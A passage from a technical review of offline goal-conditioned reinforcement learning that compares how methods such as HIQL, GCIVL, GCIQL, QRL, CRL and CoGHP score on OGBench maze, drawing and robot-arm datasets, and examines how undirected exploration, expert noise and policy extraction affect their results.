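| medium, navigate | 74.6 ±3.3 | 99.5 ±0.9 | 86.2 ±4.2 |
| medium, stitch | 79.0 ±11.3 | 97.0 ±3.2 | 83.3 ±6.7 |
| large, navigate | 55.9 ±8.1 | 80.5 ±2.9 | 85.8 ±10.1 |
| large, stitch | 14.3 ±3.0 | 25.4 ±9.9 | 76.7 ±8.9 |

HIFQL nearly solves the medium maze with either kind of data. In the large maze, it scores 55 points lower on stitch data, and QRL, a method from 2023, scores three times as high. GCIVL, which uses the same type of value function as HIQL, also matches its score there, at 14%. Since three kinds of policy all do badly with this type of value function, the values themselves are probably the main problem in the large PointMaze. This explanation doesn't apply to the ant, because HIQL reaches 67% on stitch data in a maze with the same layout. Park and colleagues list the difficulty of PointMaze and QRL's unusual success in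 it as open questions.

Other recent work has made more progress on long routes when the training trajectories are also long. *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Choi, Lee and Seo, 2026) uses a TD value function to train a policy that generates several subgoals in a row. The policy scores 78% on AntMaze-giant navigate data, compared with 65% for HIQL. However, the paper's main comparison uses only navigate data for the mazes. HIQL's score in the same maze falls to 2% on stitch data, so a high navigate score is weak evidence that a method can stitch short trajectories together.

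Another approach is to lengthen the trajectories. *ASTRO* (2025) attributes the baselines' low scores on stitch data to the short trajectories and adds longer artificial ones by joining recorded pieces. To filter out implausible joins, it samples pairs of states from each new sequence and compares the number of steps between them with a learned estimate of their distance in time. It discards the sequence if the average difference is too large. The paper reports improvements in every environment it tested. Since the method needs no new recordings, these gains suggest that the baselines' low scores come at least partly from how they use the data.

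HIFQL and Choi and colleagues' method both rely on TD values, so their scores don't show whether a contrastive or supervised method could match them. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) tries to give supervised methods the ability to stitch. It tests them on point and ant mazes that Ghugare and colleagues designed to test stitching, with one million steps per dataset. Those scores aren't directly comparable with OGBench scores because the datasets and test trips differ.

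## What happens when the data come from undirected exploration?

In OGBench's explore data, the robot has no goal, unlike in the stitch data, where it walks a short distance to one. The explore datasets cover the medium, large and teleport ant mazes, with either state vectors or pixels as inputs.

### A trained walker without a destination

Park and colleagues collected the explore data with the same trained walking policy they used for the navigate data, not with random motor commands. They gave it a new random direction every 10 steps instead of a route to follow. They also added noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 to the eight joint commands, five times as much as in the navigate data. Since the commands range from −1 to 1, the noise is often larger than the policy's output.

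Each explore dataset has 5 million steps, compared with 1 million for navigate, so a low score can't be due to fewer recorded steps. But the steps cover little net distance. If each new direction is independent of the last and no walls get in the way, a robot that walks for 500 steps typically ends up about as far from its start as a robot walking straight would get in 70.

Relabeling gives GCBC poor examples. The relabeled goal is on average 125 steps ahead in a 500-step trajectory, and by then the robot has changed direction about 12 times, so its current action has little to do with reaching that goal.

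### Scores beside the navigate data

The table gives success rates from the 2024 baselines, with the navigate score before the arrow and the explore score after it.

| Environment | GCBC | GCIVL | GCIQL | QRL | CRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze-medium | 29 → 2 | 72 → 19 | 71 → 13 | 88 → 1 | 95 → 3 | 96 → 37 |
| AntMaze-large | 24 → 0 | 16 → 10 | 34 → 0 | 75 → 0 | 83 → 0 | 91 → 4 |
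| AntMaze-medium, pixels | 11 → 0 | 22 → 0 | 11 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 94 → 0 | 93 → 0 |
| AntMaze-large, pixels | 4 → 0 | 5 → 0 | 4 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 84 → 0 | 53 → 0 |

CRL and QRL lose almost all of their score in the medium maze, even though CRL learns the behavior value and QRL learns shortest distances. HIQL does best there, but its score varies by 10 points across seeds. In the large maze, only GCIVL and HIQL ever succeed. GCIVL loses only 6 points, mainly because its score on the navigate data was already low.

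With pixel inputs, all six methods score zero in both mazes. For GCBC, GCIVL, GCIQL and QRL, this is little evidence of sensitivity to how the data were collected, because they never exceeded 22% on the navigate data either. But CRL and HIQL nearly solved the medium maze from pixels when trained on the navigate data, in which the robot travels toward goals.

### What an aimless trajectory can teach

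A simple model shows how much harder distant goals become. A robot in a long corridor chooses forward or backward at random every 10 steps and walks at full speed in between. If each 10-step stretch counts as one decision and γ is 0.99, the exact values of a goal are as follows.

| What the method estimates | Goal 100 steps away | Goal 300 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Q* | 0.37 | 0.049 |
| TD value with κ = 0.9 (GCIVL, GCIQL) | 0.29 | 0.025 |
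| TD value with κ = 0.7 (HIQL) | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| Q^β (CRL) | 0.01 | 0.000001 |

All four values rise as the robot gets closer to the goal, so an agent that had any of them exactly right would walk toward the goal. But CRL would struggle to learn its value in this corridor. If 10,000 such robots each walked for 500 steps, on average fewer than one would get as far from its start as 300 direct steps would take it. CRL takes the state and goal in each positive example from the same trajectory, so it would almost never have an example with a goal that far away, even though the data would cover the whole corridor.

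TD methods can join those parts, which fits the scores of GCIVL and HIQL. But GCIQL, whose target is nearly the same as GCIVL's, never succeeds in the large maze. The model also leaves out leg control, which the agent has to learn from very noisy actions. Leg control can't be the whole problem, because HIQL learns to walk well enough to succeed in 37% of episodes in the medium maze. The large maze's data come from the same walker with the same noise, so distance probably explains more of HIQL's drop to 4% there than leg control does.

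HIQL's two levels may explain its lead over GCIVL in the medium maze. Both methods imitate recorded actions and give more weight to those that raise the value. Suppose the weight is e³ˣ, where x is the gain in value, and the value function is exact. For a goal 300 steps away, an action that takes the robot one step closer gets only 1.3 times the weight of one that takes it a step farther away. For a subgoal 25 steps away, it gets more than 100 times the weight. In the navigate data, the recorded actions already tend to lead toward the relabeled goal. They barely do in the explore data, so a policy trained on those data has to learn which way to go mostly from the weights.

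This explanation is conjecture, and by itself it can't explain the large maze, where GCIVL scores slightly higher than HIQL. HIQL's lower κ could explain the reversal, because it makes HIQL's values fade faster with distance. Park and colleagues kept κ fixed for each method, so their results can't confirm this.

### Why does QRL fail too?

QRL's success rate in the medium maze falls from 88% to 1% when the data come from undirected exploration. It should have been the method least affected, because it looks for the shortest chain of recorded steps and wide coverage should help it find one. CRL's 3% is weak evidence against learning the behavior value, because QRL has a very different target and does no better.

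The way QRL extracts its policy may be one cause. QRL trains a model to predict where an action leads, then adjusts the policy toward actions whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal. A penalty keeps the policy near the recorded actions. In the explore data, the robot has left most places in many directions, so the recorded actions largely cancel out on average, and the penalty may pull the policy toward staying in place. GCIQL and CRL use a similar penalty and score 13% and 3%, while GCIVL and HIQL, which imitate selected actions, score 19% and 37%.

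Errors in the learned distances are another possible cause. QRL's network has to accurately estimate the length of paths with hundreds of noisy steps, and its constraint holds only on average. An explore dataset for PointMaze, where QRL is the strongest baseline and the agent has no legs to control, would help separate the two causes, but OGBench has explore data only for the ant. Training QRL's policy by weighted imitation on the existing data would also be a direct test. Park and colleagues also changed how they drew goals for policy training on explore data, so the drop from the navigate scores doesn't come purely from the difference in data.

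### A newer method on the same recordings

Choi and colleagues also tested their chain-of-goals policy, CoGHP, on two of the explore datasets. One network generates both the action and the subgoals, starting with the subgoal farthest from the robot. It receives the final goal as input throughout. As in HIQL, the network is trained to imitate recorded states and actions, with more weight on those that raise a TD value estimate.

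| Dataset | HIQL | CoGHP |
|---|---|---|
| AntMaze-medium, navigate | 96 ±1 | 97 ±2 |
| AntMaze-medium, explore | 37 ±10 | 58 ±3 |
| AntMaze-large, navigate | 91 ±2 | 90 ±3 |
| AntMaze-large, explore | 4 ±5 | 17 ±4 |

The two methods score about the same on the navigate data for these two mazes, and CoGHP scores higher only on the explore data. Its 58% also shows that the medium explore data contain enough to reach most of the test goals, so missing data can't be the main reason for HIQL's 37%, let alone for the scores near zero.

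A longer chain of subgoals doesn't seem to explain the gain in the medium maze. In their navigation settings for medium mazes, Choi and colleagues use a single subgoal 25 steps ahead, the same spacing as HIQL in OGBench. The gain must come from something else, such as the shared network or the fact that CoGHP still receives the final goal as input when it chooses an action.

Two of their experiments on navigate data from the giant maze support this. When they added noise to the subgoals during testing, HIQL fell from 65% to 33%, while CoGHP fell only from 78% to 73%. When they gave CoGHP a separate network for actions, it dropped to 56%. If an agent learns poor subgoals from aimless trajectories, a policy that can tolerate them should help. Neither experiment used explore data, though, so this explanation of the scores in the table remains a conjecture.

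CoGHP still loses 39 points in the medium maze and 73 in the large one. Choi and colleagues suggest that weakly structured trajectories give the policy too little information to learn useful subgoals. This is plausible given the distances involved. In the large maze, CoGHP's two subgoals are 50 and 100 steps ahead, but a robot that picks a new direction every 10 steps typically gets only as far in 100 steps as one walking straight gets in about 32.

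The final goals used to train CoGHP's policy also come from later in the same trajectory. In the explore data, few of those goals are far away, so the policy has to generalize from short trips to long ones at test time. CoGHP's value function trains on random goals from other trajectories, but that helps only if the policy uses the resulting values well.

Choi and colleagues leave two other recent methods, OTA and SAW, out of their comparison on explore data. OTA learns values over longer time steps, and SAW trains a single policy with the help of policies that aim for subgoals. On navigate data in AntMaze-large, OTA scores 92% and SAW 90%, about the same as CoGHP, so we can't tell from the navigate scores alone which of the three performs best on undirected data.

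### Teleporters and luck

The teleport maze is the same size as the large one, but its black holes send the robot to one of three exits at random, one of which is a dead end. Park and colleagues designed it so that an agent should learn to avoid the black holes rather than rely on a lucky exit.

Suppose two exits are equally close to the goal and the dead end offers no way out. With γ = 0.99, Q* favors the black hole only if a good exit saves more than about 40 steps over walking. GCIVL's value function treats good luck as partly under the robot's control, so with κ = 0.9 it favors the black hole even when a good exit saves only 6 steps. With HIQL's κ of 0.7, the threshold is about 20 steps. In the ideal case, QRL treats a good exit as available on demand, so it favors the black hole whenever that exit saves any steps at all.

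Even an agent with a perfect Q* would fail a third of the times it took such a gamble. Discounting rewards the agent for arriving early, but OGBench's success rate measures only whether it arrives before the time limit, so a more accurate value function doesn't guarantee a higher score in this maze.

| Teleport maze | GCBC | GCIVL | GCIQL | QRL | CRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, navigate | 26 | 39 | 35 | 35 | 53 | 42 |
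| Ant, stitch | 31 | 39 | 17 | 24 | 31 | 36 |
| Ant, explore | 2 | 32 | 7 | 2 | 20 | 34 |
| Ant, navigate, pixels | 5 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 48 | 37 |
| Ant, explore, pixels | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Point, navigate | 25 | 45 | 24 | 4 | 24 | 18 |

CRL scores highest on the ant's navigate data, at 53%. Park and colleagues think this is likely because CRL learns from what followed in whole trajectories, where dead ends appear as often as they really occur. They didn't test this explanation separately, and the other scores only partly support it.

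The best evidence that optimism does harm comes from the point robot, with which QRL succeeds in 86% of episodes in the ordinary large maze and 4% in the teleport maze. But GCIVL, which should be more optimistic than HIQL, has the highest score of the six methods in the teleport maze. GCIQL correctly averages over lucky and unlucky outcomes and still reaches only 24%. How a method handles luck evidently isn't enough to predict how it will rank.

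The explore scores for the ant are higher in the teleport maze than in the large maze. GCIVL scores 10% in the large maze and 32% in the teleport maze, HIQL 4% and 34%, and CRL 0% and 20%. One conjecture is that teleporters make aimless trajectories more useful. An ant that wanders into a teleporter crosses the maze at once, so its trajectory links places that would otherwise be too far apart to appear together. This would give CRL positive examples of distant goals and give the TD methods fewer steps over which errors can build up.

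CRL may retain less of its performance than GCIVL and HIQL because its value still depends on what the aimless robot did after it came out of an exit. Optimism may also do little harm when the agent can't learn a long walk from the data anyway, because a risky route is then better than none. No experiment has tested either idea. Counting how often the trained agents enter black holes would help test them, as would recording the same data with exits that always lead to the same place.

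CRL leads GCIVL by 14 points on the navigate data but trails it by 12 on the explore data. Both methods score well above zero on both datasets, and their scores vary by 3 points or less across seeds, so this reversal is more convincing than any comparison in the large maze. It is what we would expect if CRL does worse on aimless data because it learns the value of the behavior policy. But GCIQL and QRL lose an even larger share of their navigate scores than CRL does, so learning a value closer to the optimal one is not enough to prevent the drop.

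HIQL's 19% with pixels in the teleport maze suggests why it scores zero in the medium and large mazes. The ant has the same body and the same noisy controller in all three, and HIQL evidently learns enough leg control from images to reach some goals in the teleport maze. It probably fails in the other two because it can't find its way over longer distances, although the size of the difference is uncertain given the variation of 8 points across seeds.

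### A random drawer

In Powderworld, OGBench's drawing task, the agent must reproduce a target picture on a 32-by-32-pixel board. Each brushstroke fills a 4-by-4 square with an element such as sand, water or fire, and the elements then move and interact. For example, sand falls and piles up, and fire burns plants. The easy version has two elements, the medium version five and the hard version eight.

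A script that draws at random produced the data. Half the time it places a random element at a random position. Otherwise it draws lines and squares or fills the whole board, using random brushes. The test pictures are orderly and symmetrical, so the agent has to learn to draw deliberately from random drawings. An episode counts as a success if the finished picture is close enough to the target, allowing each pixel to be off by one position.

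Random data are less of a handicap here than they would be for a walking robot, because there are only 512 possible brushstrokes and a policy that draws at random tries each of them many times. But it can't try every board. Even if each 4-by-4 square is filled with one of just two elements, there are 2⁶⁴ possible boards, or about 18 billion billion, and the easy dataset has only one million recorded steps. To succeed, the agent has to generalize from the boards in the data to new ones.

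GCIVL performs best of the six baselines in Powderworld, though none makes real progress on the hard version. HIQL does relatively poorly, and Park and colleagues suspect this is because it can't compress such complicated images into useful subgoals. Elements in Powderworld behave unpredictably, so this is another case in which a method performs best despite being optimistic about luck.

GCIVL's advantage on random data may come partly from its value function, not only from how it extracts its policy. Powderworld's actions are discrete, so GCIQL, QRL and CRL also extract their policies by weighted imitation there, and GCIVL still performs best. But Powderworld has no dataset collected by drawing with a purpose, so we can't tell how much random collection hurts each method's performance.

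### Collectors that look for novelty

ExORL is a collection of datasets from agents that explored simulated control tasks without pursuing a particular reward. Some of these agents issued random motor commands. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, used ExORL to study agents that train without rewards and then receive an arbitrary task at test time. One such task is reaching a requested state, which they used in a point-mass maze.

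They chose three collectors:

- Random network distillation (RND) rewards the collector for finding states that its network can't yet predict.
- "Diversity is all you need" (DIAYN) trains the collector to perform many behaviors that are easy to tell apart.
- The RANDOM collector simply acts at random.

Jeen and colleagues ranked the datasets by how well an existing offline method performed in the maze after training on each, which they acknowledge is an imperfect measure of quality. RND came first and RANDOM last. They kept only 100,000 steps from each dataset, one-fiftieth the size of an OGBench explore dataset.

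The main method they studied, forward-backward representations (FB), learns how much time a policy will spend in each future state. Two networks, F and B, approximate this time by F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s₊), where s₊ is a future state and z is a vector that encodes the task. The value of an action is then F(s, a, z)ᵀz. This is the value of taking the action and then following the policy being learned, whereas CRL estimates the value of following the behavior policy afterward. FB's TD target therefore includes the learned policy's next action, which may never occur in the data.

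In the maze, FB's predicted values rose as the dataset got smaller and were higher on RANDOM data than on RND data, even though the agents' actual returns were low. FB overestimated values more when the data were worse, because those data contained less evidence about the actions the agents chose.

To correct this, Jeen and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss. Leaving out a term that keeps the choice of actions varied, it is

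α · (average value of actions the method currently favors − average value of recorded actions),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Training thus lowers the value of attractive actions that the data don't support. A second version lowers the predicted chance of reaching any later state after such an action. The researchers report that the penalized methods beat plain FB on low-quality data and did no worse on large, varied datasets.

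One experiment removes every leftward action from the RND maze data. The robot starts in the upper left and has to reach either of two goals, and the remaining data contain all the movements it needs. Plain FB reaches neither goal, while the version that penalizes values reaches both. Plain FB therefore fails because it overvalues actions absent from the data, not because the data lack necessary movements.

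GCIVL, GCIQL and HIQL avoid overvaluing unfamiliar actions when they fit their values, because they never evaluate unrecorded actions. GCIQL, CRL and QRL can still make this mistake during policy extraction, when they search for actions that score well. But it probably isn't what ruins their results on OGBench's explore data. The joint commands there are so noisy that the data contain a wide range of actions, which leaves these three methods far fewer unfamiliar ones to overvalue than FB had with 100,000 steps.

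## Does noise in an expert's actions help or hurt?

OGBench's explore data combine heavy noise with a walker that has no destination, so the low scores there don't isolate the effect of noise. The benchmark's robot-arm datasets are better suited to measuring it, because scripted experts that can handle the objects collected all of them, and each task has two versions that differ in how noise disturbs the expert.

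### Two ways to disturb a scripted expert

Each of the arm's actions consists of five numbers that move the gripper along three axes, rotate it, and open or close it. In the Cube tasks, the arm has to move one to four blocks into a requested arrangement. Scene adds a drawer, a window and two buttons that lock and unlock them. Puzzle is a grid of buttons, from 3×3 to 4×6, in which pressing a button changes its color and its neighbors' colors. Success depends only on the objects, so the arm can finish in any pose. The scripts move random blocks to random places, handle random objects or press random buttons, without pursuing the test goals.

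For the *play* datasets, Park and colleagues used an open-loop expert, which plans a movement and carries it out without reacting to where the arm ends up. This expert is non-Markovian because it follows a plan, and the noise added to its actions drifts slowly from step to step. For the *noisy* datasets, they used a closed-loop, Markovian expert, which recalculates its action from the current state at every step. The noise here is larger and independent at each step, and its strength changes from one episode to the next, so some episodes are nearly optimal while others stray widely.

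A closed-loop expert can withstand more noise than one that never corrects its errors. Suppose noise with standard deviation σ shifts the gripper at every step, and the expert removes half of the remaining error each time. The gripper's error then typically settles at about 1.15σ. Without corrections, it reaches about 4.5σ after 20 steps, and more if the noise keeps pushing in one direction. The closed-loop expert's noisy data should therefore contain many small disturbances followed by corrections.

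The play and noisy versions of a task have the same number of steps and the same trajectory length, but they differ in so many other ways that a difference in scores can't be attributed to the noise alone.

### Better on some tasks, worse on others

The table gives success rates for agents that receive state vectors, with the play score before the arrow and the noisy score after it. It leaves out the four-block task, where every method scores zero. The standard deviation across seeds is at most 7 points, with three exceptions, all on the noisy data: 9 for GCIVL on cube-single, 19 for GCIVL on puzzle-3x3, and 11 for HIQL on puzzle-3x3.

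| Task | GCBC | GCIVL | GCIQL | QRL | CRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cube-single | 6 → 8 | 53 → 71 | 68 → 99 | 5 → 25 | 19 → 38 | 15 → 41 |
| cube-double | 1 → 1 | 36 → 14 | 40 → 23 | 1 → 3 | 10 → 2 | 6 → 2 |
| cube-triple | 1 → 1 | 1 → 9 | 3 → 2 | 0 → 1 | 4 → 3 | 3 → 2 |
| scene | 5 → 1 | 42 → 26 | 51 → 26 | 5 → 9 | 19 → 1 | 38 → 25 |
| puzzle-3x3 | 2 → 1 | 6 → 42 | 95 → 94 | 1 → 0 | 3 → 30 | 12 → 51 |
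| puzzle-4x4 | 0 → 0 | 13 → 20 | 26 → 29 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 7 → 16 |
| puzzle-4x5 | 0 → 0 | 7 → 19 | 14 → 19 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 3 | 4 → 5 |
| puzzle-4x6 | 0 → 0 | 10 → 17 | 12 → 18 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 6 | 3 → 2 |

Whether noisy data helps depends at least as much on the task as on the method. With one block, every method does better on the noisy data, and GCIQL almost never fails. With two blocks, GCIVL, GCIQL, CRL and HIQL all do worse, as they do in Scene. In the smallest puzzle, noise adds 27 to 39 points for GCIVL, CRL and HIQL and makes no difference to GCIQL.

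Park and colleagues describe results on the play and noisy data as mostly similar, except that several methods struggle with the play data, which are narrower and non-Markovian. GCIQL fits this description on average, scoring 34% with both kinds of data across all nine tasks. But its results on individual tasks can differ widely. With noisy data, it scores 31 points higher on cube-single and 25 points lower in Scene than it does with play data.

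The gains in the larger puzzles may also be limited to easy goals. On the noisy 4×5 data, GCIVL and GCIQL both score 19%, with a standard deviation that rounds to zero. This would happen if the agents nearly always solved one of the five test goals and never solved the other four. In that case, the noisier data made them more reliable at an easy goal without teaching them to solve any harder ones.

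The idealized analysis predicted that methods with values close to Q\* would tolerate more noise than CRL. This matches the results on cube-double and Scene, where CRL loses 80% and 95% of its score and GCIQL loses 43% and 49%. However, CRL's play scores are low to begin with. Noise also roughly doubles CRL's success rate on cube-single and raises it tenfold in the smallest puzzle, so a method that learns the behavior value can still benefit from a noisy expert.

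### Do the noisy data lack long sequences?

One possible reason for the losses on cube-double and Scene is that noise ruins some of the expert's operations, and longer tasks depend on more of them. If noise ruined one operation in five, two in a row would succeed 64% of the time. Eight in a row, the length of Scene's longest test task, would succeed only 17% of the time. The noisy data might then contain too few complete operations for an agent to learn how they fit together.

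Results from agents that receive only camera images are evidence against this explanation. Their datasets come from the same two kinds of script and are the same size.

| Task, pixels | GCBC | GCIVL | GCIQL | QRL | CRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cube-single | 5 → 14 | 60 → 75 | 30 → 48 | 41 → 10 | 31 → 39 | 89 → 99 |
| cube-double | 1 → 5 | 10 → 17 | 1 → 22 | 5 → 6 | 2 → 6 | 39 → 59 |
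| scene | 12 → 13 | 25 → 23 | 12 → 12 | 10 → 2 | 11 → 15 | 49 → 50 |
| puzzle-3x3 | 0 → 1 | 21 → 20 | 1 → 26 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 73 → 70 |
| puzzle-4x4 | 10 → 7 | 60 → 47 | 16 → 49 | 0 → 0 | 10 → 6 | 60 → 84 |

When learning from images, all six methods do at least slightly better on the noisy version of cube-double, and HIQL reaches 59%, compared with 2% when learning from state vectors. The noisy recordings must therefore contain enough information to reach most two-block goals. In Scene, noise makes almost no difference to five of the six methods.

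Training from images differs from training from states in several ways that could affect these scores. Park and colleagues randomly crop the images during training on manipulation tasks, which makes the networks less dependent on irrelevant details. With images, but not with state vectors, they also let the lower policy's training shape HIQL's subgoal code. They suspect that this code causes HIQL's poor results from states. The policy-extraction settings also differ between play and noisy data. The drop on cube-double may therefore come from how an agent represents and uses the noisy data, though we can't say which part is responsible.

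Newer results from state vectors lead to the same conclusion. Choi and colleagues trained CoGHP, their chain-of-goals policy, on the noisy Cube datasets. It scores 97% with one block, 54% with two and 42% with three, while the highest scores among the six baselines are 99%, 23% and 9%. SAW, another recent method, scores 77%, 19% and 17%. Many of the baselines' failures with two and three blocks are therefore not due to missing data.

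Choi and colleagues attribute HIQL's 41% score with one block to its lower policy, which receives only the subgoal and can lose track of the final goal. That can't be the whole reason, because HIQL has the same structure when it learns from images and scores 99%. Their experiments suggest that the network architecture could also be a cause. When they replaced CoGHP's network with a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and trained it on the same data, its score with one block fell from 97% to 19%. The choice of network alone can therefore make a noisy dataset look almost useless.

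The main comparison for CoGHP uses only noisy data for Cube and only play data for Scene, so it doesn't show how sensitive CoGHP is to noise. On the Scene play data, CoGHP scores 78%, compared with 63% for SAW and 51% for GCIQL.

### Changing only the strength of the noise

In a separate experiment, Park and colleagues varied the strength of the noise in the noisy datasets for cube-single and puzzle-3x3 while keeping the expert the same. When they removed the noise, the trained agent's success rate on cube-single fell from 99% to 6%, even though the noise-free expert is the better demonstrator. They conclude that people who collect data may need to prioritize coverage well above optimality.

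The drop from 99% was almost certainly measured with GCIQL, whose score on the standard noisy dataset matches that figure. No other baseline scores above 71% there from state vectors. The result doesn't show whether CRL or QRL would lose a similar share of their success. GCBC scores only 8% with noise, so its score couldn't fall much.

GCIQL scores 68% on the play data, so the smaller, drifting noise in those data may already provide much of the necessary variety. Some of that variety may come from the play expert's plans, which can lead to different actions in the same state. Either way, scores differ less between play and noisy data than between data with some noise and data with none.

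### Why a perfect expert is hard to learn from

Suppose the arm is approaching the only block on the table. A Markovian expert without noise always takes the same action, μ(s), in a given state s. If a function Q(s, a, g) fits the recordings, then so does

Q(s, a, g) + h(s, g) · (a − μ(s)),

for any h, because the added term is zero for every recorded action. The recordings thus contain no information about whether a slightly different action would be better or worse. GCIQL improves its policy by moving each action in the direction in which Q increases, and here that direction depends on how the network happens to fill the gap. The penalty for straying from recorded actions limits the damage, but more recordings from the same expert don't solve the problem.

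Noise in an expert's actions makes it possible to compare different actions taken in similar states. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the data contain n examples near a given state, a simple regression estimates the effect of an action with an error proportional to 1/(σ√n). Halving σ therefore doubles the error, as would discarding three quarters of the data.

Independent noise also isolates the effect of a single action better than the play expert's own variety does. When the play expert moves left, it may be carrying out a plan to take the block left, so what follows reflects the whole plan. A leftward push from noise is unrelated to the expert's intentions. For CRL, this independence can also be a drawback, because noise weakens the link between an early movement and where the arm ends up.

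A noise-free dataset also contains no examples of recovering from errors. A trained agent makes small errors that the expert didn't make, and these take it to states where it has no example to follow. If it has a 1% chance of straying at each step and never recovers, it gets through 100 steps 37% of the time. Recovering from nine errors out of ten would raise that to 90%.

The cube-single scores suggest that recoveries alone don't help cloning much. GCBC trains on the same recoveries in the noisy data as the other methods, but it improves only from 6% to 8%. Relabeling may hide their benefit, though. The relabeled goal is on average 250 steps ahead in these 1,000-step trajectories, and moving one block takes roughly 100 steps, so the arm has often moved the block again by then. In those cases, a recovery that helps with the current grasp has little to do with the goal GCBC receives.

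Adding more noise can't keep helping, because at some point the expert would hardly ever grasp a block. Park and colleagues therefore refer to the right amount of noise, and the best amount for one method or task may not be best for another.

### An earlier case for noisy experts

*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) argues that offline RL can learn more from a noisy expert than cloning can from a perfect one. Its tasks have a fixed reward and no variable goal, but the argument about coverage is much the same for goal-conditioned RL.

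They measure how well the data match the best policy with a number C\*. It is the smallest number for which the best policy visits no state-action pair more than C\* times as often as the data do. For data from a perfect expert, C\* is 1. If an environment has S states, the dataset has N steps, the effective horizon is H = 1/(1 − γ) and the total reward per episode is at most 1, then cloning falls short of the best policy by at most about

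(C\* − 1)H/2 + SH/N,

leaving out constants and logarithms. More data reduce the loss from unfamiliar states, SH/N, but not the loss from imitating a flawed expert, (C\* − 1)H/2. For an offline RL method that avoids rarely recorded actions, the corresponding limit is

√(C\*SH/N) + C\*SH/N,

which goes to zero as N grows, even if the expert is flawed. With perfect expert data and no further assumptions, no method can guarantee a smaller loss than cloning does, up to logarithms. This changes if noise makes the data cover everything the best policy does with any regularity. Kumar and colleagues show that the limit for offline RL can then grow with √H, while the limit for cloning on expert data grows with H.

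That comparison indicates a trend more than it proves an advantage. The total reward is at most 1, so no policy can fall short by more than 1, which is less than the limit of √H. The proof also assumes a finite set of states and uses no neural networks.

Their experiments provide more direct evidence. They compared cloning with CQL, the conservative TD method from the early D4RL tests, on three robot-arm tasks with image inputs. The noisy data come from a scripted expert with added noise and include failed attempts. All the datasets for a task are the same size, and each result is an average over three seeds.

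| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| open-grasp | 33.2 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| close-open-grasp | 17.4 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| pick-place-open-grasp | 14.5 | 23.5 | 85.7 |

Replacing expert data with noisy data raises CQL's success rate by about 41 points on the first two tasks and 62 on the third. These gains are relative to CQL's tuned scores on expert data. Without tuning, it scores between 12% and 23% on that data. The comparison doesn't include cloning on the noisy data, so it doesn't show how much the same noise would hurt a supervised method. In a small gridworld, offline RL's advantage over cloning increased as Kumar and colleagues replaced more of the expert data with random data.

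Unlike the OGBench agents, CQL also gets a reward that identifies failed attempts. An agent that relabels goals treats a failed grasp as a successful way of leaving the block where it was. But GCIQL's near-perfect score on noisy cube-single data shows that an agent can benefit from a noisy expert without such a reward.

Starting the expert from more varied places can also widen coverage. When Kumar and colleagues did this in the medium AntMaze, keeping the expert's behavior the same, CQL's success rate rose from 56% to 67% and cloning's from 53% to 55%. The ± figures are as large as 8.7 points, so this is weaker evidence than the results with the arm. Where noisy demonstrations are easy to obtain, the researchers recommend collecting them, for example by training a cloned policy and recording its attempts, including mistakes.

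They also explain why some mistakes do little harm. An arm can approach an object along many paths, and only a few *critical* states, such as the moment of the grasp, require a precise action. Offline RL can use rewards to learn which deviations are harmless, whereas cloning copies good and bad deviations alike. By the same reasoning, noise during the approach should give an agent useful variety with little harm, while noise during the grasp may make the attempt fail.

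The part of the argument most relevant to CRL is about one-step methods. If the behavior policy rarely takes good actions, a single step of policy improvement using its value function may not be enough. On noisy data from seven Atari games, a one-step method scored well below CQL, even though Kumar and colleagues tuned the one-step method by letting it play the games.

The closest comparison in OGBench is between GCIQL and CRL. GCIQL's lead over CRL is larger on the noisy data than on the play data only for cube-single, where it is 61 points rather than 49. With noisy data, the lead falls from 30 points to 21 on cube-double, from 32 to 25 in Scene and from 92 to 64 on puzzle-3x3. GCIQL is clearly the better of the two methods for the robot arm, but these results give little reason to attribute its advantage to noise.

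## How much depends on policy extraction and tuning?

GCIQL and CRL estimate different value functions, but a success rate measures the policy that a later training step extracts from those values. That step can keep the policy close to the recorded behavior even when the values are exactly right. OGBench's scores also depend on how Park and colleagues tuned this step, which they did differently for different kinds of data.

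### Two ways to turn values into actions

GCIVL and HIQL use *advantage-weighted regression* (AWR), which imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to the better ones. It looks for the policy that maximizes the average of

exp(α · A(s, a, g)) · log π(a | s, g),

where s and a come from a recorded step. The advantage A is how much better the action is than what the agent would normally achieve from s. GCIVL has no Q-function, so it uses the gain in value over the recorded step, V(s′, g) − V(s, g). The temperature α sets how strongly the weights favor good actions, and at α = 0 the method is GCBC.

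The ideal solution is proportional to

β(a | s, g) · exp(α · A(s, a, g)),

where β(a | s, g) is the share of action a among the training examples with that state and goal. If an action never appears in the data, its share is zero and no advantage can raise it. A rare action needs a large advantage to outweigh the common ones.

Suppose a robot in a corridor has a goal 300 steps away, and every recorded action is a full step toward the goal (+1) or away from it (−1). Even if the robot's estimate of Q\* is exact, the better action is worth only about 0.1 more on OGBench's reward scale. It therefore gets 2.7 times the weight of the other action at α = 10, and 1.3 times at α = 3. At test time, OGBench's robots take the mean of the policy's action distribution, so at α = 10 this robot moves toward the goal only if more than 27% of the recorded actions did, and at α = 3 only if more than 43% did.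 If only 10% did, it moves away from the goal at both settings.

GCIQL and CRL use *DDPG+BC*, which combines deep deterministic policy gradient with behavioral cloning. It maximizes the average of

Q(s, μ(s, g), g) + α · log π(a | s, g),

where μ is the policy's own mean action and a is the recorded one. CRL uses its classifier output f in place of Q, and QRL uses a version based on predicted distances. Here α is the weight on cloning, so a larger α keeps the policy closer to the data, the reverse of its effect in AWR.

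OGBench gives the policy's action distribution a fixed standard deviation of 1, so the log-likelihood is minus half the squared distance between the two actions, plus a constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives

μ = ā + (slope of Q at μ) / α,

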